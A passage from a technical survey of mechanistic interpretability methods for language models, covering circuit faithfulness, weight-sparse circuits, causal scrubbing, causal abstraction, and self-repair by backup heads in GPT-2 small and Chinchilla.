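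They attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components take their input from the residual stream, and ablating everything outside the circuit changes that input. One circuit may then score higher only because the inserted values disrupt it less. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the signals from outside the circuits to their values in the intact model. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that gave the better circuit the higher score. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the possible groups of connections was enough.

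This is good evidence that the inserted values contribute to the errors, but it doesn't show that restoring signals would improve rankings in general. Every selected pair was already misranked, so any change in the ranking could only be an improvement. Geng and colleagues also tried up to 50 restorations per pair and kept those that worked, although they confirmed each success on new prompts. They present the procedure as a diagnostic, not a replacement for faithfulness, because restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute itself.

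The behavioral yardstick is limited too, because it also runs each circuit with resampled values everywhere else. The "better" circuit is therefore the one that better reproduces the model's answers in a similarly distorted context, and the results naturally match faithfulness scores that use resampling more closely than those that use zero ablation. Only the final answer counts, so a circuit can change the output probabilities considerably without losing a point, or lose one through a tiny change between two nearly equal answers. Two circuits can also give the same answers by different mechanisms. The published docstring circuit agrees with its model only 34% of the time on this yardstick, and several automatic methods found circuits that did better on average, but those circuits are not necessarily more accurate accounts of how the model works.

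### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

One response to these difficulties is to train networks whose circuits are easier to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they pruned the network to the part the task requires. The remaining circuits often contained neurons that corresponded to recognizable concepts and had few enough connections for a person to follow. In a post announcing the paper, Gao added that each circuit applies to a whole task, whereas some other methods find a different circuit for each prompt.

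*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main result that, at a given level of performance, weight-sparse models usually had smaller circuits than ordinary ones, and the circuits looked interpretable. But pruning searches for the smallest set of neurons that performs well with everything else ablated, and such a set may work differently from the full network.

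Drori tested the pruning method on a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the original task, the model should continue a prompt such as "when Rita" followed by an action and a comma with "she", or with "he" if the name is male. The nonsense version changes the required answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes (single entries in the network's internal vectors) that was right more than 95% of the time. The original task needed about 10 nodes for similar performance, so the method distinguishes the real task from the nonsense one, but not by much.

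The circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the models they came from. One attention head read the name by attending strongly to it in the full model, but attended equally to every token in the pruned circuit. It still picked up the name because the only nodes left for it to read were active on names and almost inactive on other tokens. In another circuit, a node's activity at the end of the prompt indicated the gender of the first name, but it did not in the full model.

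These differences can lead to wrong predictions about new inputs. In a simplified version of IOI, each prompt contains two names, and the model should complete it with "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can then succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's, and the two rules give different answers only when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must mostly use the first rule. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that were almost always wrong on these prompts.

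The final normalization step can also make a few nodes look sufficient when each contributes only a little to the right answer, because pruning shrinks the residual stream and normalization then scales up what is left. When Drori held the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. This was only a partial fix, since it improved the circuits' answers on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but made them worse in the smaller one.

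The criticism applies less directly to the original circuits, because Drori used zero ablation while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Drori switched because zero ablation gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful, while adding about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Drori also limits the conclusion to the pruning method and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is worthwhile. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao argues for this training because it guarantees that components interact through few connections, although it takes a great deal of compute. That guarantee does not depend on the pruning method used afterward.

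Readers of Drori's post disagreed about how much the results prove. One objected that a large enough search will find something useful even among random parts, and that this doesn't make the parts of a trained network uninformative. Another reported similar problems with a different way of dividing up networks, and argued that with enough components to choose from, a search can ablate a set whose effects cancel to produce the desired answer. The suggested remedy is to ablate random or deliberately unfavorable subsets of the components outside the circuit, rather than all of them at once, so that a circuit that depends on one particular cancellation would fail.

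## Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness test doesn't change the circuit's own signals, so it can show that a set of components is enough for a behavior but not what each component does. The IOI circuit would still score 87% even if Wang and colleagues had mislabeled every head in it, because the score depends only on which heads they left running. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes a way to test the labels as well. If a head signals only whether some name occurs twice, replacing its output with its output from any other sentence with a repeated name should leave the network's performance unchanged. Causal scrubbing makes many such replacements throughout the network at once and measures how much of the performance remains.

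### The algorithm

A hypothesis consists of two graphs and a map between them. One graph is the network's actual computation, divided into components however the researcher likes. The other is a simplified version in which each node stands for something a person can understand, such as "the first number is greater than 3". The map assigns each simplified node to one component, and any component without a node is irrelevant under the hypothesis. The researcher doesn't need to know how a component encodes its information, because the test relies only on which inputs should be interchangeable for that component.

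The algorithm works backward from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random and keep its correct answer.
2. Start at the output. For each relevant component that feeds into it, draw a random input that agrees with the current one on whatever that component supposedly represents.
3. Take the values of all the irrelevant components that feed into the same place from one unrelated random input.
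4. Move to each relevant component and repeat steps 2 and 3 there, treating the input just drawn for it as the current one. Continue until only the network's inputs are left.
5. Run the network forward on this mixture, compare the result with the reference answer, and average over many repetitions.

A component that feeds into several others can get a different input on each path, so each path in effect has its own copy of the components along it.

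This example adapts one from Redwood Research. Each input is three whole numbers from 1 to 6, all equally likely, and the right answer is "yes" if the first or second number is greater than 3. Under the hypothesis, component A detects whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, D turns on if A or B is on, and C is irrelevant. Let the reference input be (5, 6, 2), for which the right answer is "yes".

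| Component | What the new input must match | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | One of the first two numbers is greater than 3, as in (5, 6, 2) | (4, 1, 6) |
| A | The first number is greater than 3, as in (4, 1, 6) | (6, 2, 3) |
| B | The second number is not greater than 3, as in (4, 1, 6) | (2, 3, 5) |
| C | Nothing | (1, 5, 4) |

If the hypothesis is right, A is now on, B is off, and D still gives "yes", although no part of the calculation used the reference input. B would have been on for (5, 6, 2), but the hypothesis allows this change because D needs only A or B to be on.

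### Percentage of loss recovered

Scores for causal scrubbing usually refer to loss, the penalty that training minimizes, which is near 0 for a confident right answer and very large for a confident wrong one. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft by the same team, define

percentage of loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − normal loss)

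The normal loss is the intact network's loss and marks 100%. The random loss, which marks 0%, is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs. Scrubbing does this when the hypothesis is that the output is unrelated to the input.

Chan and colleagues point out that the result is not really a fraction. It exceeds 100% if scrubbing disables something that was making the network perform worse, as the negative name movers do on IOI. It falls below 0% if the swapped signals push the network toward wrong answers so consistently that shuffled outputs would score better.

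The same formula works with accuracy. Suppose a researcher overlooks A in the three-number example and claims that the network checks only the second number. When that number is greater than 3, the scrubbed network always gives the right answer. Otherwise its output depends on A's value for a random input, which matches the reference answer half the time. Its accuracy is therefore 75%. Shuffled outputs would be right 62.5% of the time, so the hypothesis recovers (75 − 62.5)/(100 − 62.5), or 33%.

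A nearly trivial hypothesis can also score 100%. If its only node is "the network computes the right answer", scrubbing swaps outputs only between inputs with the same right answer, so the score stays at 100%.

### Balanced parentheses

The team first tried the method on a small transformer they had already studied by other means. It has three layers of two heads each and classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They believed it applies two tests. The count test checks that the string has equally many opening and closing parentheses. The depth test checks that, reading from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. The string "())(" passes the count test but fails the depth test because its last character is an opening parenthesis.

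The intact network's loss was 0.0003, and the random loss was 4.30.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count test, and head 2.1 carries the depth test | 0.52 | 88% |
| The same, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% |
| The improved version, plus an account of how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from head 0.0 | 0.53 | 88% |
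| The improved version, plus the claim that head 2.1 combines a separate depth test from each position | 0.97 | 77% |
| The same, with the depth test adjusted to where head 0.0 really attends | 0.68 | 84% |
| The account of heads 1.0 and 2.0 and the adjusted account of head 2.1 together | 1.22 | 72% |

In all six hypotheses, the same three heads pass the result to the output, yet the scores range from 72% to 93%. The percentage is therefore a measure of how well a claim describes the information a circuit uses, not a measure of the circuit itself. Correcting the claim raises the score, as happened when the team added the check on the first parenthesis. Adding detail usually lowers it, because a more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps and so has more chances to be wrong. A single run testing the last hypothesis mixes signals from up to 51 different strings.

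Head 2.1 reacts to a failure at any position, so one misleading signal among about 40 can make the network call a balanced string unbalanced. With the unadjusted depth test at each position, the loss on balanced strings was 3.61.

A high total score is also weak evidence for any one part of a hypothesis. The score was 88% when the team drew head 0.0's output from strings that agreed on the count test, and still 84% when they drew it from completely random strings. Only that difference of four percentage points supports the claim about what head 0.0 passes to heads 1.0 and 2.0.

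The choice of zero point inflates these scores. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of about 0.57, or 87% recovered by the formula. That is well above the 72% of the most detailed hypothesis. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hypothesis, because the scrubbed network still makes confident predictions, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss, while the constant model avoids extreme probabilities. The scrubbed network was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". This is real but modest evidence that the hypothesis describes the network, weaker than "72% explained" suggests.

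### Induction

The second experiment tested the standard account of induction in a two-layer language model with no MLP blocks. Chan and colleagues chose prompts ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss on these prompts was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different text. They set 0.160 as 100% and 0.213 as 0%, so the percentages are shares of the 0.053 reduction in loss that the two heads contribute. These percentages aren't comparable with the scores for parentheses.

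The standard account makes three claims about an induction head. What it copies depends only on the token it attends to, its query depends only on the current token, and its keys depend only on what the previous token head read one position earlier. Separately, these claims recovered 90%, 51% and 79%. Together they recovered 35%, and the team then revised them step by step:

| Hypothesis | Recovered |
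|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Add the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads intact where they affect queries and keys | 91% |
| Instead of leaving them intact, treat three of the four as if they always attended to the current token when forming queries | 86% |
| Allow for tokens at which the previous token head behaves unusually, such as those after quotation marks | 89% |

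The drop from 91% to 86% was deliberate. The earlier hypothesis leaves four heads intact, which implies only that they matter somehow, while the next one describes what three of them do. Choosing between them requires a judgment, which the percentage can't provide, about whether the added detail justifies the five-point drop.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' path patching test later gave the standard account a similarly low score. Goldowsky-Dill also worked on causal scrubbing, and the two tests are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests would be. Most of these induction hypotheses specify only which paths matter, not what they carry. For such a hypothesis, causal scrubbing amounts to resampling everything outside the chosen paths, which is nearly what path patching does.

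### How a false hypothesis can pass

The effects of omitted components can cancel out. In an example from Chan and colleagues, induction heads add 10 to the right answer's logit, an inhibitory head subtracts 3, and other components add 3. A hypothesis that includes only the induction heads predicts the correct total of 10, even though it omits the inhibitory head and the other components. Chan and colleagues don't expect exact cancellation often, but a researcher who keeps adding helpful components until the score reaches 100% could produce it accidentally.

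Drawing signals separately can also hide an error. In the parenthesis network, the team made the unadjusted account of head 2.1 more detailed by splitting its input at each position into four parts and drawing each part from a different string. The score should have fallen, but it rose from 77% to 84% because the mixture diluted the misleading signals that had triggered head 2.1. The more detailed hypothesis also allows all four parts to come from the same string, which gives 77% again, so the team rejected the higher score.

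A hypothesis can even give the scrubbed model information that the original model lacks. Chan and colleagues imagine a game in which a model must guess a bit that it cannot compute. A right guess earns 2 points in an easy round and 10 in a hard one, while a wrong guess loses 1 point in an easy round and 20 in a hard one. The model guesses in easy rounds and answers "I don't know", for 0 points, in hard ones, so it averages 0.25 points. Suppose a researcher describes the easy rounds correctly but claims that the model gives the right answer in hard rounds. For a hard round whose answer is 0, scrubbing draws from all rounds in which the model supposedly outputs 0. About half of these are easy rounds in which it happened to guess 0, so the scrubbed model earns 10 points in about half of the hard rounds. Its average rises to about 2.6. A score so far above normal would be a warning, but a smaller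 gain could offset the drop caused by leaving a mechanism out of the hypothesis.

The data set also limits the test. If two features always occur together, swaps can't show which of them a component detects. For a long text, the data set may contain no other input with the required property, so there is nothing to swap in. In the toy network, if the planner P works on every input in the data set, a hypothesis that omits the backup B recovers 100%, just as a circuit without B has a faithfulness of 100%.

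Redwood Research acknowledges most of these limits, along with an inconsistency in the method. Scrubbing swaps signals only between inputs that have exactly the same value at a node, yet the researchers accept hypotheses that score well below 100%. The exact-match requirement makes it hard to test a component that encodes a continuous quantity, even though inputs with nearly equal values should be nearly interchangeable.

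As a remedy, they propose an adversary who can add details to a hypothesis to change the score as much as possible. Each added detail forbids some swaps. In the cancellation example, the adversary would add the inhibitory head, and the predicted logit would drop from 10 to 7. The researcher would then have to account for the missing 3. However, the method lets researchers rewrite the network's graph in any way that leaves its outputs unchanged, and the team did not know how to combine two hypotheses based on incompatible rewrites. They suspect that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation.

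The amount of computation required is a more practical obstacle. The algorithm follows every path separately, and in the worst case the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. For example, a hypothesis with ten stages and two routes through each has 1,024 paths.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places causal scrubbing in a general theory alongside activation patching, path patching and other methods. In this theory, a simplified causal model describes a network accurately if interventions on the two have matching effects. A researcher can test this with interchange interventions, replacing a component's value with the value it takes on another input, making the corresponding change in the simplified model, and comparing the results.

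Causal scrubbing makes only those swaps that should have no effect, while interchange interventions also include swaps that should change the answer. In the three-number example, an interchange intervention could run the network on (5, 1, 2) but give A its value from (2, 6, 3). A should turn off, and because B is already off, the answer should change from "yes" to "no". Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because A should be on for one input and off for the other.

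The same interchange intervention can refute a hypothesis that is too vague for causal scrubbing to test. Suppose a researcher claims that A and B each carry all three numbers, and that D checks the second number in A's copy and the first number in B's. This is wrong, because A detects only whether the first number is greater than 3, and B only whether the second is. But no two different inputs agree on all three numbers, so scrubbing must give A and B the same input it drew for D, and the hypothesis recovers 100%. If the claim were true, giving A its value from (2, 6, 3) would leave the answer at "yes", because 6 is greater than 3, but the network answers "no".

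Causal scrubbing is also stricter in that it treats each path separately. It can therefore combine signals from more inputs than interventions on the ordinary network graph can, and some errors appear only in those combinations. But it compares average losses, so lower loss on one input can offset higher loss on another, whereas interchange tests usually compare outputs case by case. Each method therefore accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects.

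### Use since 2022

A few months after publication, one of the developers commented on Redwood Research's post that they no longer knew how to interpret the percentages. The low scores showed that the explanations were incomplete, but an incomplete explanation might be good enough for some purposes and useless for others. The developer suggested judging explanations by what they help people do, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

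Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later reviewed the work and still considered the metric by far the most reasonable one available. Shlegeris described its main contribution as negative results, including "mediocre results" on IOI, which led the team to stop working on interpretability. Shlegeris gave three reasons why few others adopted the method: it is a nuisance to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and the field pays little attention to whether its explanations are faithful. A commenter replied that researchers had used the method with some success on very small models, including networks trained on modular arithmetic, where the published explanation held up well.

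In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as the two popular ways to check causal claims about circuits. Many circuit tests check less than causal scrubbing does. For example, Gao and colleagues tested weight-sparse circuits with mean ablation, which does not check what each neuron represents. Automatic search does not produce the labels that causal scrubbing tests. ACDC, which causal scrubbing inspired, returns only a set of connections, so a person must first label what they carry.

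## Backup circuits and self-repair

Removing the three name mover heads from GPT-2 small should cost the model most of its preference for "Mary" over "John" on the IOI task. But when Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, set the output of all three heads to zero, the logit difference fell by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. (They used one sentence template instead of 15, so the intact figure differs from the earlier 3.56.)

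Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads while checking that they had not missed any copies of the name movers. They removed all three name movers at once by mean ablation, and to their surprise, the logit difference dropped by only 5%. They then repeated their path patching on the ablated model to see which heads now wrote directly to the output, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John".

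Gong and colleagues measured how much the logit difference falls when they remove the heads separately and together:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

When either group is ablated, the other maintains most of the behavior. Researchers call this self-repair, where later components compensate for an ablated one by changing their output.

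The backups do only part of the repair. In the intact model, the name movers add 2.52 directly to the logit difference, the eight backups add 0.57, and the other 133 heads together subtract 0.77. Without the name movers, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39. The backups therefore replace about 1.1 of the missing 2.52, and the other heads replace about 1.2. Part of that 1.2 probably comes from the negative name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one of these, head 10.7, normally lowers the logit difference by 1.25 but raises it by 0.27 when the name movers are removed.

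### The Hydra effect

IOI is a narrow task in a small model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual recall prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they compared the direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the effect of ablating the layer. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with outputs resampled from 15 other prompts.

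For most layers and prompts, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect, and the two measures were well correlated only in the late layers. The researchers had expected the ablation effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes what it writes to the output and also deprives later layers of information.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute much more, while the remaining attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The ablation also affected late MLP layers. These layers normally lower the score of the model's top answer, which the researchers call erasure, but lowered it less after the ablation.

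The two responses can produce the same drop in score. In the toy network of rules R, planner P and backup B, removing P lowers the score by only 1 point because B takes over. If B is replaced with an eraser that subtracts 5 points whenever P is working, the intact network scores 4 + 6 − 5 = 5 and the network without P scores 4, so removing P again lowers the score by 1 point. In this second network, the drop is small because P was adding only 1 point on balance, and nothing takes over its work.

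In the middle layers of Chinchilla, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variation in how later layers changed, though this 92% is not the share of the logit restored. Almost all of the response at that layer came from reduced erasure.

### Rescaling, erasure and counterweights

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads and from selected prompts to ordinary text. For each token, they define

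self-repair = (change in the right token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, especially in later layers, but it was usually incomplete.

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some self-repair, although this model has no attention or MLP block after them. The cause is the final normalization step. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the residual stream shortens the stream, so normalization divides by a smaller number and leaves everything else slightly larger:

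change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

Here S and S′ are the normalization divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the logit is 15, the head adds 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. Zero ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream most reliably, and for one head in Pythia-160M it could raise the right answer's logit even when the head had been increasing that logit.

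The share of self-repair that comes from normalization rescaling varies between settings. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization divisors at their values from the intact model, the effects of the backup heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit still grew about 80% as much. Rescaling can only amplify a preference that other components already supply, so it can't explain how a head starts copying a name.

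Rushing and Nanda traced the MLP part of the repair to a small number of erasure neurons, which differed from prompt to prompt. The amount of repair also varied from token to token. Some ablations led to almost no repair, while others led to so much that the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token did not predict the damage from ablation at all. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have one simple explanation.

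Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, they identified one or two "core" neurons that carry more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of removing the core's signal outright, they varied it. A dose λ of +1 leaves a core neuron at its normal value, −1 gives it the value it takes on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured the contribution of later components at each dose and found that it followed a straight line:

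contribution = own + γλ

A component that stayed idle until the core failed would have a flat line with a sudden rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights because they push harder against the core as its signal gets stronger. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses between them, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fit the same linear pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

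The proportion of counterweights can't be generalized, since Ahmad and colleagues tested only components whose weights clearly promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. A true backup can also produce a straight line. In the toy network, turning P down gradually would make B's contribution 5(1 − p), a straight line that reaches zero when P is fully on. A counterweight differs from an idle backup because it opposes the answer in the intact model, as the main examples do. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowers the verdict score by 2.1 at the normal dose and raises it by 3.9 at the most extreme one.

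The dose scale may also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. Zero and mean ablation each insert the same value on every prompt, so they remove more of the signal on some prompts than on others.

### Why networks repair themselves

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, because Chinchilla was trained without it and still repairs itself, but it could have contributed in GPT-2. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the self-repair of head 9.9, a name mover, increased as researchers trained GPT-2 small further on IOI sentences. The paper suggests that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit created more backups, but it did not test this.

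McGrath and colleagues find self-repair puzzling because it protects a model against ablations that never happen in normal use. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks a component, which would favor networks that can cope with the loss. Rushing and Nanda favor a different explanation, iterative inference, in which each layer moves the prediction a little closer to the answer. Later layers would then do more whenever earlier ones had done less, and self-repair would be a side effect. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) instead proposes that self-repair arises from the hierarchical structure of language in the training data, and that it requires a text to contain redundant evidence for the same prediction.

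Some redundancy may also come from studying a narrow task. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce exact duplicates, but two heads with different functions on text in general can have the same function on IOI sentences.

### Conditional co-ablation

Finding backups by removing groups requires a good guess about which components belong together. Gong and colleagues propose a method that needs only half of that guess. The researcher names a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and the method ranks every other component u by how much its ablation effect grows once S is gone:

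growth of u = E(z_S − z_Su) − E(z_0 − z_u)

Here z_0 stands for the intact model's logits, and z_u, z_S and z_Su for the logits without u, without S and without both. E measures the squared size of a change in the logits across the whole vocabulary, giving more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability.

In the toy network, B's effect grows from 0 to 5 when P is removed. R's effect stays at 4, so its growth is zero, even though R has a larger effect than B in the intact network. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the method takes 283 evaluations, far fewer than testing all 10,296 pairs would take.

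Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are invisible to the usual scores. They imagine a network whose output is

output = base + [q + (1 − q)b]w

where q is 1 while the primary works and 0 once it is gone, b is the backup's activation, and w is the change in the logits that produces the behavior. Another component, n, is just as active as b but does not appear in the formula. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Ablating b or n therefore changes nothing, and the gradient for each is zero. A score that uses only a component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network must rate the two equally. Once q is 0, b supplies the whole behavior and n still supplies nothing.

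The proof does not cover every measurement of an intact network. The eight IOI backups give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Ranking heads by this weight alone identifies the backups very well, but a researcher would need to know what a name mover does to think of using this ranking.

Gong and colleagues compare rankings by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score about 0.5.

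| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Attention to the right name in the intact model | 0.96 |

Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only about 0.40, so the method responds to which heads are missing, not just to the amount of damage. The comparison somewhat favors conditional co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by examining the model after removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of idle name-copying heads using only the intact model. On that list, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

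They then added the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit that lacked backups. This cut its incompleteness, the gap between how the circuit and the full model respond to losing the name movers, from 0.47 to 0.24. The circuit with the eight published backups has a gap of 0.30. But a small gap does not prove that the added heads are the right ones. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal gave a gap of 0.18, even though only one of the eight heads it chose was a published backup.

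Gong and colleagues ran a more direct test by freezing heads. After removing the name movers, they held the eight published backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that the backups could not respond to the removal. Freezing them lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and freezing the eight heads the method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90.

The evidence is weaker outside IOI name movers. Across 12 tests with four kinds of primary set, the rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it performed averaged only 0.12. The method is also poorly suited to finding counterweights, because it detects effects that grow. The eraser in the modified toy network has an effect of 5 points while P is working and none once P stops, so its score would be negative even though it accounts for all of the apparent repair.

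### The dispute over the IOI backups

Vaidyanathan and colleagues directly tested whether each backup head matters more once the name movers are removed. The table shows how much each head raises the logit difference in the intact model and how that effect changes when the three name movers are removed.

| Head | Behavior | Effect in the intact model | Change without name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
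| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | +0.066 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | 0.336 | +0.028 |
| 11.2 | Attends to the first "John" | −0.359 | +0.596 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers have about the same effect before and after the removal. Head 11.2 changes the most, from favoring the wrong name to favoring the right one.

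One possible reason Vaidyanathan and colleagues disagree with Gong and colleagues is that they used different kinds of ablation. Gong and colleagues set heads to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted outputs from a paired prompt with three unrelated names. Later heads might respond differently to a zeroed name mover, which writes nothing, than to a patched one, which writes a name that is not in the sentence. But zero ablation clearly did not create the conditional co-ablation result, since the method did slightly better with mean ablation (0.974) and resampling (0.961). The resampling drew on ordinary IOI prompts, so it does not exactly reproduce the paired patch.

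The two papers also measure different things, which probably matters more. Conditional co-ablation counts changes across the whole vocabulary, and less than 1% of each backup's effect, by its squared measure, is on the choice between the two names. A head can therefore score highly without becoming more important to the logit difference.

In both papers, the average effect of the eight heads on the logit difference rises, from 0.05 to 0.10 in Gong and colleagues' experiments and from 0.06 to 0.19 in Vaidyanathan and colleagues'. The papers differ on which heads count as backups. Conditional co-ablation ranks only four of the eight in its top eight, so a high ROC-AUC does not show that every head on the list is a backup.

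Some of the disagreement comes from how the heads were originally selected. Wang and colleagues chose heads with a large direct effect after the removal, whether or not that effect had grown. Heads 10.10 and 10.1 were already copying the right name in the intact model, where they rank 4th and 6th of all 144 heads by denoising. They look more like additional name movers than backups that take over only after a failure. Calculating both scores for each head under the same ablation would show how much disagreement remains, but neither paper does this.

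### Whether an idle backup has any control

The argument for assigning the toy network's B no control while P is working is that changing B alone never changes the score on those inputs. A measure that credited B for what it would do after an ablation would also have to credit every component for what it might do in some damaged version of the network.

One argument for assigning B some control is that removing P causes a drop of 1 point instead of 6 only because B is there. Anyone who tried to stop the behavior by deleting P would fail. McGrath and colleagues raise the same problem for Chinchilla, asking whether responsibility lies with the layer that acts in the intact network or with the parts that would compensate if it were removed.

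GPT-2 small's backups are partly active even in the intact model, which makes the first position harder to apply to them. Removing all eight causes a drop of 0.30, slightly more than removing the three name movers, so each group's removal share is 11% or 12%. The backups also respond to partial failures. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers by a quarter, the average effect of removing one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062. If the name movers are naturally weaker on some sentences than on others, the backups probably make up part of the difference without any ablation. They would then help determine how strongly the model favors "Mary", even if they rarely determine which name it outputs.

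B's control is likewise zero only on inputs where P is active. Suppose P is inactive on one input in ten. B then supplies 5 of the 9 points on that input, and its removal share across all ten inputs is 5/99, or about 5%.

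## How the measured share depends on the inputs chosen

B's share of about 5% depends on the assumption that P is inactive on one input in ten. If P were inactive on half the inputs, B's share would be 25/95, or 26%, even though the network would be the same. Any share measured over more than one input depends on three choices: which prompts to average over, which counterfactual prompt to pair with each, and how to combine the results into one number.

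### Combining the results

Suppose removing a component lowers the score from 10 to 9 on one prompt and from 5 to 1 on another. The removal shares are 10% and 80%, for an average of 45%. But the component accounts for 5 of the network's 15 total points on the two prompts, or 33%. Averaging the percentages weights every prompt equally, while dividing the totals gives more weight to prompts on which the network has a strong preference. Both methods are valid, but a paper that reports only an "average share" could mean either. Averaged percentages also become erratic when some intact scores are close to zero, as Miller and colleagues found for the IOI circuit.

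An average can hide a circuit that matters on only a few inputs. Suppose a planner changes the network's action on 1% of inputs and has no effect on the rest. It then determines 1% of actions on average, and its median effect is zero. If an agent takes 100 actions per episode and the rare inputs occur independently, the planner still changes at least one action in 63% of episodes. One action may be enough to decide the outcome. A researcher who tests 200 random inputs has a 13% chance of seeing no effect from the planner. One who tests only the inputs on which the planner and the rest of the network disagree would find that the planner controls 100% of actions. A report is more informative if it gives both how often a circuit changes the output and how large the change is when it does.

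Effects in real networks are usually less extreme but still uneven. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that, for most heads in the IOI circuit, the denoising effect varies between prompt pairs by more than its average size, so a head may have no effect or a negative one on many pairs.

### The choice of counterfactual

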